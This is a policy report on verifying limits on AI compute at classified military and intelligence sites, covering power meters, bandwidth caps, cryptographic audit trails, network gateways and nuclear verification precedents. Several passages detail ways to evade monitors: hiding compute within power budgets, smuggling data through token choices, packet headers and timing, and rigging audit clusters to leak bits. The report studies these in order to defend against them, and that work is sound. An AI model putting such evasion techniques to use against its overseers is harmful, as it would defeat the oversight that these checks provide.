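On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the host chose numbers that took less energy to multiply for its declared work, the energy saved on each declared operation could therefore power about two hidden ones without the total exceeding what the declared work could explain. The hidden work is then limited by the chip's time. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42 per cent of that time,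 and hidden 8-bit work runs at twice the speed in the other 58 per cent. The hidden work then equals 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in 16-bit format. This is an upper limit, but a schedule constructed in the same study hid 0.41 times the chip's capacity.

With the tightest restrictions, including reruns of the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, the upper limit fell to 0.059. If the same fractions held for 1,000 H100s, the time needed to complete a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would rise from ten days to 198. But a classified site could achieve this lower limit only if the work were rerun somewhere the host trusted.

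### Limiting the machines instead

**Bandwidth.** Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and one megabit a second between pods. That is enough to carry text in and out of a model, but about 100 times too slow for several pods to train a model together, even with methods that need 10,000 times less communication than usual. Inspectors could check the network equipment and cables without reading any code. They would learn the number and size of the pods, but not what the chips were computing.

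Limiting bandwidth would considerably hinder permitted work. At one megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Work with images or video would suffer, and large simulations would be impossible because they exchange data among thousands of chips throughout a run.

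A cap between pods also does not slow a single pod. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 91 days. A pod of 16 would need two years and could still hold the 405-billion-parameter model in memory, so pods of that size would suit the draft's limit better.

Cheaters might still link small pods. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models groups of 16 H100-equivalents connected by ordinary 100-megabit internet links. Two groups could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years using $1.6 million of hardware, and seven could match DeepSeek-V3 for $6.3 million. A one-megabit cap would be 100 times tighter than those links, but the groups could exchange data less often. By Rahman's formula for a 250-billion-parameter model, going from 18 to 1,000 training steps between exchanges lowers the part of efficiency that depends on exchange frequency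 only from 94 to 85 per cent. If the formula holds at 1,000 steps, the cap would delay a patient cheater much less than Scher and Thiergart intended.

**Operating rate.** A treaty could instead make every chip run slowly. Breakout time rises in proportion to the slowdown, so 1,000 H100s would have to run at about 1.6 per cent of full speed to need two years instead of 12 days. Hardly any permitted work would be practical at that speed. The inspecting side would learn the site's maximum capacity but not how the host used it.

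Disabling a chip's circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would slow AI training and inference without affecting most simulations. Nvidia's published figures for the A100 are 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format and 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit format, so training would take 16 times as long. Inspectors would need to know only that the circuits are off, so the restriction would reveal almost nothing about secret work. But the host could use the chip's software to turn the circuits back on, unless the restriction were built into hardware that both sides trusted. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit rate or number format, while five limit bandwidth or delay.

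Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than working out what it is doing. In the A100 experiments, a chip with no work still drew 63 to 96 watts. A thousand idle chips would draw at least 63 kilowatts, while chips that were off would draw nothing. Inspectors could seal the circuit breaker, put a current sensor on the supply, and look for other cables or batteries. A thermal camera would provide a second check.

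The host loses all use of the chips while they are off. The inspecting side also learns how many are off and when the host wants them back, which could warn it of an operation. A partial shutdown may be more practical. If 984 of 1,000 chips were off, the host could use the other 16 for any secret work, and they would still need two years to reach the banned amount.

### A weapons laboratory's supercomputer

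El Capitan, the nuclear weapons computer at Lawrence Livermore, could complete a banned run in a little over six hours on the MIRI drafters' assumptions about efficiency. This estimate uses the reported total of 44,544 processors and the manufacturer AMD's rating of about 980 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each, almost the same as an H100. The processor count is consistent with the machine's peak speed, which works out at about 63 trillion 64-bit operations a second per processor, close to AMD's published figure of 61 trillion.

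None of the physical limits suits this machine. Small pods or a severe limit on speed would end its large simulations. A ban on low-precision arithmetic would leave the simulations mostly intact, but the machine is so large that it could train in 64-bit arithmetic instead, taking about eight days at half its peak speed. Verification would therefore have to rely mostly on measurement.

| Measurement | Value for detecting training | What it could expose |
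|---|---|---|
| Daily total of 8-bit and 16-bit operations | High, unless the host trains in 64-bit format | Amount of AI work at the laboratory |
| Share of traffic in large exchanges among all servers | Fairly high | Little, if only the share leaves the site |
| Power of the whole machine, twice a second | Uncertain, because simulations also run in cycles | Start, length and stages of each simulation |
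| Map of which servers exchange data, and when | High | How the code divides up the simulated weapon |
| Detailed current or radio signals from each chip | High | Possibly the programs and data themselves |

The power meter is less useful here than at a commercial site. A simulation calculates one small time step, exchanges results between servers and starts the next, so its power use can rise and fall much as it does in training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their detector responds to any regular cycle of this type. Permitted inference could also trigger it, for example if an intelligence agency ran a large batch of intercepted messages through a model overnight and the chips worked in step.

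Detailed signals from individual chips would be the most dangerous for the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and parameters of AI models from physical signals. A probe that could do this to a neural network might also reveal something about a weapons code. Discarding most of the signal before anyone analysed it would help. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, because most of the useful information was at low frequencies. Their probe would need testing on El Capitan's processors, which combine a CPU and a GPU whose signals might mix.

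Counting low-precision operations offers the best trade-off between what inspectors learn and what the laboratory reveals. Suppose the laboratory could perform up to 10^22 such operations a day without further checks. That is about 0.3 per cent of what the machine could do, and at that rate a banned run would take 100 days. A sealed counter would report only whether the total had stayed below the limit. The counter would miss training in 64-bit format, so a second device could check whether large exchanges among all servers made up an unusual share of the traffic. Both devices would have to sit inside the machine, where the laboratory would be most reluctant to allow them.

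A version of Kimpson's signature check might also work. Livermore publishes small unclassified programs that imitate how its large codes use a computer. Inspectors could read those programs, record the signals they produce and treat anything very different as suspicious. They would not need to record a weapons simulation, so the host could not slip training into the recording. But only the laboratory knows how closely its secret codes resemble the public ones, and a poor match would cause constant false alarms.

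If El Capitan also ran the AI assistants that Livermore has planned, the count would often exceed the limit. Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted inference from training while the same machine was also simulating weapons. The laboratory could make this easier by giving the AI work a fixed section of the machine with its own power meter and limited links to the rest.

### When inference advances AI

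All these methods address whether a site is training a large model, but this matters less if a site can advance AI without training one. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts at a task is inference, and training adjusts the parameters only afterwards. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. If a model makes 16 attempts and is then trained only on the best one, inference accounts for 16 of every 19 units of computation, or about 84 per cent.

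A host could split the two stages between sites, with a classified site generating and scoring the attempts and a second site training on the selected ones. The classified site would pass every test described above, because it would be doing only inference. A bandwidth cap would not help much, since it has to let text through. At Scher and Thiergart's cautious figure of 17 bits per token, 10 billion tokens could leave through a one-megabit-per-second link in two days.

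Research is the larger concern. By 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work at leading AI companies, including writing code and running experiments. A state could use existing models at a secret site to look for better training methods, then apply the results elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a cheater who does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and saves the large training run for monitored machines. Inspectors reviewing that run might notice the new method, but they would not have that chance if the training also happened in secret. Because inference needs relatively few chips, checks on what it is used for would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

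*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that controls based only on training computation will eventually need support from tests of what models can do or produce. At a classified site, a treaty would in practice have to either limit how much inference the site performs or allow inspection of what the inference is for.

A limit on the total amount of computing is much easier to reconcile with secrecy, because the inspecting side needs to know only the total. It could set that total by limiting the number of chips with power. But enough computing for useful intelligence analysis is also enough for useful AI research. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 16 chips running Llama 3.1 405B generate about 1,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a thousand chips could support roughly 1,000 AI agents, each producing 60 tokens a second day and night. The total would be the same whether the agents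 were translating intercepted messages or designing their own successor. Any fixed limit would also allow more research as models improved.

Scher and Thiergart also mention limiting the size of model that a site can run. Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit format does not fit in the memory of eight H100s, so isolated groups of four chips could not run it efficiently. This limit would keep the largest models out of a site without anyone reading its data. However, developers can compress models to fit in less memory, and smaller models keep getting better.

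Inspecting content could distinguish translation from AI research, but it would require access to the most sensitive material at the site. An analyst's questions can reveal what an agency knows and what it is trying to find out. No host would let a foreign inspector read them, so an automated examiner would have to read them inside the site and report only whether it had found prohibited research. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as prohibited research, since software that speeds up a weapons simulation, for example, might also speed up AI training.

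The examiner could read a random sample of sessions rather than the whole log. If one session in 100 involved prohibited research, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them 99.3 per cent of the time. The sample would be worthless if the host could keep sessions out of the log, and a power meter is too imprecise to reveal missing sessions. A limit on total use might be enough for a site with a few dozen chips, which could support only a few dozen agents. A site with 10,000 chips could do a great deal of research within any limit that still left it useful, so the inspecting side would need some check on content.

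## Auditing records that never leave the site

An automated examiner inside a classified site could check what the AI chips had been doing if it had records that the host could not alter afterwards. The host would want those records to stay in the building. Cryptography can meet both demands by letting the host keep the records while the inspecting side holds only a fingerprint of each one, which it could later use to detect any change.

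### How a fingerprint fixes a record

The fingerprint is a commitment, like those that could hide a site's list of chip serial numbers. A hash function produces it by turning a record of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing one comma in the record produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint, or to work backwards from a fingerprint to an unknown record. If the host sends a fingerprint on Monday and produces the record on Friday, a computer can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the same record existed on Monday.

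Short, predictable records are an exception, because an outsider can guess their contents and check each guess against the fingerprint. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chatbot whose output is fingerprinted one token at a time. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the inspecting side could fingerprint them all in advance and look up each token of the output. For longer passages, they calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10^20 possibilities in a month, enough to guess a sensible passage of up to about seven tokens. Fingerprinting 100 network packets together would solve the problem for chatbot text. A military network that carries short messages in fixed formats might need larger batches.

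A commitment also doesn't guarantee that a record is true. The host could commit to a false one, so an audit has to test whether the chips did what the record describes.

### One record, from cable to verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a complete design for such audits, for use by rival states that do not trust each other's chips. It is a 2026 working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya asks outside experts to find its mistakes.

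Suppose an analyst asks an AI model at a military data centre to translate an intercepted message. The request reaches a monitored group of servers through a cable, and the translation comes back the same way. A network tap copies everything on the cable, including file transfers and maintenance sessions, and cannot distinguish the translation from the rest. It cuts the stream into groups of packets and fingerprints each group, using circuits that nobody can reprogram.

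Only the fingerprints go to the inspecting side, over an optical fibre. The tap adds no time stamps, because the last digits of a precise time could hide a message. Instead, both sides note when each fingerprint arrives. The host computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that nothing else has left. It then stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a catalogue linking the fingerprints to pieces of work.

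Weeks later, the inspecting side picks some fingerprints at random, and one of them covers the translation. The inspecting side sends its request into a sealed room at the data centre through a link that carries data only inwards. The host supplies the original traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The host trusts one, the inspecting side trusts another, and a third party trusts yet another.

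Each cluster checks the traffic against the fingerprint, reassembles the request and the answer, and reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the same translation. It then applies the treaty's rules, for example by checking that the work was inference and the model was approved. If the clusters agree, the verdict goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the message can contain only the fingerprints that the inspecting side asked about.

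An audit can also end without a clean verdict:

- If the host cannot produce traffic that matches the fingerprint, it fails the audit.
- If the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration was false or something malfunctioned, and an investigation follows.
- If the clusters disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room, and an investigation follows.

The reruns must match the original outputs exactly, because if auditors accepted near matches, a host could choose among the acceptable answers to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rates, a 1,000-chip site would need about 65 days to send out a 140-gigabyte model. Exact matches are difficult because AI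 chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. Cankaya therefore requires the host to record the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model in software, but the program is an unoptimised proof of concept.

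### Catching work that leaves no record

Taps record only what crosses a cable, so a hidden training run that sent nothing out would leave no trace in the fingerprints. A commercial cheater would eventually want to move the finished model or sell access to it, but a military might be content to use it inside the base. The monitored boundary therefore has to run around the AI servers, with the analysts outside it. Any use of a secret model would then pass through a tap, and a rerun with the declared model would not reproduce the secret model's answers.

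Cankaya thinks a boundary for inference could enclose as few as several hundred chips. Training would need a larger boundary, or taps on the much busier cables inside the cluster.

Auditors could also look for spare capacity. The records show how much work the host declared, and the sealed clusters can estimate how much machine time it should have taken. A host could still claim that its chips were idle the rest of the time. Cankaya proposes an optional memory challenge, in which the inspecting side fills the servers' memory with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A server secretly holding a model would not have room for all the data. The test reveals nothing about the secret work, but it does interrupt that work. Filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. Experiments on this are at an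 early stage.

### The gateway

Fingerprints fix the contents of messages, but a host could also hide information in packet headers or timing. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to remove this hidden information. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through one or more of these gateways.

A packet header contains several numbers that the sender can choose freely. A client that opened 1,000 connections a second could send about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day by choosing between two port numbers for each connection. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones, sets all padding to zero, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. If one side alone chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number, reveals it, and combines it with the other's so that neither can control the result.

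To prevent a host from sending hidden data through packet timing, the gateway holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. On a 100-gigabit link with a 10-millisecond schedule, a host could still send up to 19 bits per interval by varying the number of packets. It could send far more by changing the order in which packets from different connections leave. The proposed remedy is to fix both the number of packets per interval and their order.

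The device that computes the fingerprints belongs to a rival and could leak the host's secrets over the line that carries fingerprints to the inspecting side. A fibre splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that the light divides between them, gives the host an exact copy of everything sent. It contains no chip, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The light might still carry a hidden signal in its wavelength or timing, so the host's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at regular intervals. A second splitter returns a copy of this output to the inspecting side's device, which checks that the host has not altered the fingerprints.

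The complete gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than one typical data-centre link. Many of the gateway's parts are in commercial use. The German stock exchange, for example, taps its own network to record trading. Other researchers have scrubbed packet headers at 100 gigabits a second with a reprogrammable switch, but according to Cankaya nobody has built the same function into fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably require. Other open questions are how to install and power the equipment securely, and how it should raise an alarm when its processors disagree. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

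The gateway is useless if the host has another way to communicate with its servers, such as radio or signals on the power lines. The shielding and power filters at many classified sites would help, but they are meant to stop outsiders from listening. The inspecting side would have to confirm that they also stop the host from secretly communicating with its own machines.

### How many records to check

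If a fraction p of the records is false, and auditors check k records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1 per cent of records are false. Each check has a 0.999 chance of finding an honest record, so the chance that all 3,200 do is 0.999^3200, or about 4 per cent, and the audit catches the host about 96 per cent of the time. That rate hardly depends on the total number of records. A 1,000-chip site producing 2,000 tokens per chip each second, with one token per packet and 100 packets per fingerprint, would generate about 630 billion fingerprints a year, of which 3,200 checks would cover about one in 200 million.

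The number of checks a treaty needs depends on the size of the violation. Under the MIRI drafters' assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. The table assumes that the host covers a hidden run with false records and every record represents the same amount of computation.

| Hidden run | Share of the year's records | Chance that 3,200 checks find it | Checks for a 95% chance |
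|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (reporting begins) | 0.0032% | 10% | 94,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 0.032% | 64% | 9,400 |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 0.32% | Over 99.9% | 930 |

An annual sample of 3,200 would therefore be more than enough to detect violations of the main ban, but poor at catching undeclared runs just above the reporting threshold. Those runs would be ten times easier to find at a site with 1,000 chips.

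The formula also assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If it did so only half the time, the 96 per cent in the original example would fall to 80 per cent.

The records to audit must be chosen at random after the host has sent the fingerprints, or the host could falsify only the records that nobody would check. Random selection also protects the host, because an inspecting side that could choose freely might ask about the night of a military operation and learn something from whether the audit went normally. The coin-flip method that supplies the gateway's random numbers could also choose the sample.

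### Why faults need a budget

Suppose the inspecting side's cluster in the sealed room contains a hidden program that deliberately returns a wrong verdict if the record contains the word "submarine". The clusters then disagree, so nothing leaves the room. The inspecting side learns from the missing verdict that the record mentioned a submarine. This leaks one bit of information, and to the host it looks like an ordinary breakdown.

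Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. That number has to allow for accidental breakdowns. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, 24 similar chips in the sealed room would have about four failures a year.

Four faults could leak more than four bits, because which audits fail also carries information. If the inspecting side received a separate result for each of 3,200 audits, up to four faults could be placed among them in about 4.4 trillion ways, enough to encode about 42 bits. Thirty-three faults could encode a 256-bit encryption key. Releasing a single verdict for the whole batch would cut the leak to one bit, though one breakdown could then force both sides to repeat the batch. Wiping the clusters' memory between audits would also help, because a rigged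 cluster could not carry a secret from one record to the next.

A host could also abuse the budget by making its own cluster disagree whenever a record was about to expose a violation, but the four allowed faults would seldom be enough to hide a banned run. At the 10,000-chip site, a run of 10^24 FLOP would put an average of about ten false records into the sample, and the chance of four or fewer is about 2.5 per cent.

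### Other layers of evidence

Cankaya's design relies mainly on taps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats taps as one of its six layers, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Difficulty at a classified site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed logs of the chips' work | Secret work would run on chips that keep logs for a rival |
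| Network taps | Samples of traffic between chips or servers | Foreign devices would sit beside secret traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, with reruns of declared work | Readings show the site's rhythm, and reruns need its data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff could break secrecy laws by reporting |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Few people may know what the whole site does |
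| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | The site's defences are built to stop it |

Using several layers helps because a method that defeats one may fail against another. A host that tampered with taps, for example, would need help from engineers, who might report it. The chip, tap and sensor layers are the least ready. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states could probably get round them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology but would be hard to use at an intelligence agency. To protect informants, the proposed programme would regularly send relevant employees to a building guarded by the inspecting side, so that nobody could tell which of them had reported something. An intelligence agency would be very unlikely to send its cleared staff to private meetings with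 a rival.

The scheme also targets work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which is well above the MIRI draft's limits. Under the draft's assumptions, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform nearly 40 times the computation of the smallest banned training run.

### Could the records go to a joint data centre?

The analysis can happen outside the host's site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing simple verification hardware in each data centre and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The joint centre would run the compliance checks without revealing the data. They expect rules on data-centre computing to become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, even if a treaty has to cover secret military and intelligence uses of AI.

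One joint centre would be easier to build and guard than a sealed room at every site. But the records would have to travel to it, and a state would probably never send classified records to a building full of a rival's equipment. Encryption would protect the records on the way, but the centre would have to decrypt them to rerun the work. Someone could also copy the encrypted data in transit and store it until they could break the encryption. The centre would become an exceptionally valuable target if it held secrets from many agencies.

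Cankaya keeps confidential data at the monitored site, even when it is encrypted, but acknowledges that each additional sealed room is another place where secrets could leak. There is practically no tolerance for leaks to the inspecting side.

A compromise would be one sealed room per country, at a secure site that the host country guards and connects to its own classified network. The data would never leave the host's control, but the room would bring together secrets that agencies normally keep separate, so a nuclear laboratory and a signals intelligence agency might each insist on its own room. The joint centre could still handle commercial records and test equipment for the sealed rooms.

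### Adapting the audit to classified work

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway around commercial chatbots that serve outside customers. Using deliberately wasteful assumptions, they estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. At the same cost per chip, drives for a 1,000-chip site would cost about €225,000.

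A classified site might instead take in satellite images and send out large simulation files, so its storage needs could be very different. The auditors would also have to trace nearly every outgoing byte to declared work. Cankaya asks outside experts how feasible this is even at a commercial site.

The number of fingerprints alone would show how busy the site was, because more traffic produces more of them. Delaying them would help. The tap could also keep the individual fingerprints inside the site and send out one combined fingerprint a day, which would be the same length however busy the site had been. Cankaya suggests combined fingerprints to stop the host from dropping some of them on the way, not to hide activity. Using them to hide activity would require a new way to select samples without revealing how many records exist. The host would also have to withhold the optional public version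 of the manifest, which labels each record by type.

**Encryption.** If a site encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway can fingerprint the encrypted version. The host keeps the keys, and the sealed clusters use them to decrypt the sampled records once the keys are no longer in use. This suits a secret network because the foreign device on the cable never handles readable data. However, a host that chose its own keys could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys by coin flip, but a rival's device would then help generate the keys for a military network, and the rival might learn them. Someone would still have to invent a safe method for classified networks.

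*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers several options for checking work other than AI. The host could move the work to processors unsuited to AI, or auditors could examine the code to confirm that it is not AI. Auditors could also rerun a simulation between two of its saved states. At a weapons laboratory, a rerun would put a warhead design into the sealed room, and even a few bits leaked from there could matter. Large jobs would also be hard to rerun. Repeating one hour of a 10,000-processor job on 100 processors would take at least 100 hours, and the data might not fit in their memory. Examining the code once and then confirming that the same program is running would be more practical, but nobody has shown how to do that for a secret code on a machine like El Capitan.

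**Retention.** Some agencies erase an analyst's exchange with a model as soon as it ends, but an audit needs the record kept until someone has had a chance to select it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which mentions classified intelligence as a possible problem, suggests keeping records for only a few days, or letting inspectors use the fingerprints to choose a small sample that the host must store. Either would greatly reduce the amount of secret material in storage. However, auditors could no longer re-examine old records with better software, an ability Cankaya considers an important deterrent. A host might welcome this, since it would limit what future software could extract. The paper also suggests exempting small data owners, because a large violation would need many of them to collude. That reasoning fails at a military site, where all the users work for the same government.

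**Permitted training.** Sealed clusters could check a reportable run on classified data without showing the data to inspectors, which would solve a problem the MIRI draft leaves open. The host would save copies of the model during training, and the clusters would repeat randomly chosen stretches between consecutive copies. A cheater might join records from different runs, or write training code that secretly loads parameters prepared in advance. Requiring random starting parameters and a random order of training data makes such tricks harder. But in reinforcement learning the model often produces its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle it beforehand. That form of training would need other checks, and researchers have done only limited testing of the existing ones.

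Some hosts might refuse to let a rival's computer read classified records under any conditions. As a fallback, Cankaya proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the host prove a statement about its records without giving them to another computer, but these currently take far more computation than a rerun. A host that accepted the sealed room would probably still forbid the clusters to leave it, because they would have processed classified data. The inspecting side would therefore have to examine its own computers for tampering inside the host's building, under the host's supervision. It could take a glass splitter home to examine, because a splitter stores nothing.

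## Equipment that both sides can trust

The host of a classified site may fear that a monitoring device will collect secrets and pass them to the inspecting side, while the inspecting side may fear that the host has altered the device so that it always reports compliance. Reducing one fear can make the other worse. If the inspecting side builds the device and keeps the host away from it, the host cannot know what is inside, but if the host builds it, the inspecting side cannot rely on its reports. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem for three decades, and many of the proposals for AI chips are based on their methods.

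### Information barriers for warheads

An inspector can check that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring the radiation coming from it. But a detailed measurement would also show how much nuclear material is inside and help a specialist work out the design. An information barrier puts a simple computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyses the full measurement, applies an agreed test and shows the inspector only a green or a red light.

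Cankaya cites two such systems as precedents for the sealed audit room. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could examine completely. TRIS used custom hardware that could perform only one operation on a compressed radiation reading.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to put the idea into practice in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The two governments wanted to place surplus weapon material under IAEA inspection while some of it was still in secret shapes. The IAEA's staff include citizens of countries without nuclear weapons, so they could not see the measurements. The planned barrier would indicate whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Engineers built prototypes, but the governments never put any material under the scheme.

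Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify their dismantlement. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a weapon, British officials played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. Engineers from both countries designed the information barrier together.

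Even when both sides design a device together, whichever side is last alone with it could alter it so that it no longer matches the design. The usual solution is to build several identical copies, pick one at random for use, and let each side take others apart. The host looks for hidden transmitters or memory, and the inspecting side looks for anything that could make the device falsely show a pass. The host would rarely let a device leave after it had measured a warhead, so inspectors dismantle unused copies.

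Suppose there are N copies, one side has secretly rigged r of them, and the other side dismantles k of the copies not in use. The chance that the rigged equipment goes into use undetected is

P = (r / N) × C(N − r, k) / C(N − 1, k)

If there are ten copies and three are dismantled, the cheater does best by rigging two, and succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. The other side finds a rigged copy about 53 per cent of the time. These odds would deter many cheaters, but they hold only if whoever takes a rigged copy apart recognises the alteration. That is a reasonable assumption for a box of simple circuits, but much less so for a modern processor.

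### The test-ban protocol

The most detailed rules the superpowers agreed for such equipment concern nuclear explosions. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It entered into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had held joint experiments in which each side's nuclear experts assessed the other's methods of measuring a test's explosive power, or yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of these experiments with making ratification possible.

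If a test's planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, the treaty's verification protocol allowed the inspecting side to run its own cables down a hole about 11 metres from the one that held the weapon. The cables recorded how fast the shock wave moved through the rock, and experts could calculate the yield from that speed. But cables that close can also pick up signals from the weapon itself, which could help a rival understand its design.

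The protocol therefore required an "anti-intrusiveness device" in each cable to interrupt any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied devices of types both sides had approved, and the inspecting side's staff installed them while the host watched. Until the final rehearsal, either side could test or touch a device only while the other watched. When everyone left the area before the explosion, the host took sole control of triggering the devices. The inspecting side had some protection against abuse of this control, because the devices were not allowed to interfere with the yield data, and its recording station had equipment to monitor how long the interruption lasted.

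The inspecting side also had to bring two identical sets of its main equipment. The host chose one for use, added its own seals to the containers, and could examine the other for up to 30 days without the inspecting side present. The procedure for cables was stricter. The host mixed the cables from both sets, divided them at random into two new sets, and then chose one for use, so the inspecting side could not plant a special cable in one set and hope the host would choose it. The host could also cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it was inspecting.

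A similar rule covered the results. After the explosion, the inspecting side made two identical copies of the recordings while the host's staff watched. The host picked one, and the other was the only data the inspecting side kept. The inspectors could not return to their recording station alone, and they got the equipment back later.

Much of this would transfer to a power meter or network tap. The inspecting side could bring two identical meters and let the host choose one to use and examine the other. Both sides would then seal the one in use. The host could also supply a filter that removed fine detail from the signal before the meter recorded it. Secrets would be harder to protect in a data centre, because a meter would run beside secret work for years, giving a hidden flaw many more chances to leak something than in the test-ban equipment, which had to protect secrets only during a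 single explosion.

### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

An information barrier still measures the secret and relies on electronics to hide it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the detectors never hold the secret. The method borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

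The inspecting side first needs a reference warhead that it believes is genuine, perhaps one it picked at random from a deployed missile. It then wants to know whether a second object matches it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

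The following numbers are invented for illustration, with a target of 1,000:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 700 | 450 | 300 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 | 700 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons through a fake | 300 | 800 | 700 |
| **Total for a fake** | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

For a genuine warhead, the inspector sees 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the design, because anyone could have predicted that result. The fake lets too many neutrons through in the middle, and the excess at detector B reveals it.

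A dishonest host could try to hide the fake by loading detector B with 200 instead of 450. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which one goes behind the reference warhead. If detector B starts at 200 in both sets, the reference warhead gives 750 instead of 1,000, which exposes the cheating. If it starts at 200 in just one set, the host escapes detection only when the inspector puts that set behind the fake, which happens half the time. The chance of escaping detection in all five of five rounds is one in 32, or about 3 per cent.

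Neutron counts also fluctuate randomly, by roughly the square root of their average. If the starting counts were exact, repeated measurements would vary by about 17 at detector A and 26 at detector C, and an inspector could work out the secret counts from those variations. The host therefore makes the starting counts fluctuate in the same way, so that every total varies by about 32. The fake's excess of 250 is nearly eight times that, so it still stands out.

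*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the principle experimentally. Its detectors contained no electronics and used a superheated emulsion in which neutrons produce bubbles. They could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing the objects' shape or composition.

Later researchers tried a different kind of neutron, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. Computer simulations in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* suggested that a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* followed with an experiment in 2019. The host places a filter in the beam with the object and doesn't tell the inspector what the filter is made of, so the inspector sees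 only their combined effect. At most, the inspector can work out an upper limit on the amount of material in the warhead. According to the paper's calculations, a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would make that limit too loose to be useful.

None of this has become a standard inspection method. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2023 paper that applied neural networks to encrypted warhead measurements, still described the best procedure as an unsolved problem after decades of research. The host must also align the warhead accurately to protect its secrets, because a badly aligned one would produce uneven totals that reveal something about it. For AI, the main obstacle is that a data centre has no reference object to match. The nearest equivalent is to rerun a piece of work and compare the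 two results, as in the sealed audits.

### Secure areas on chips

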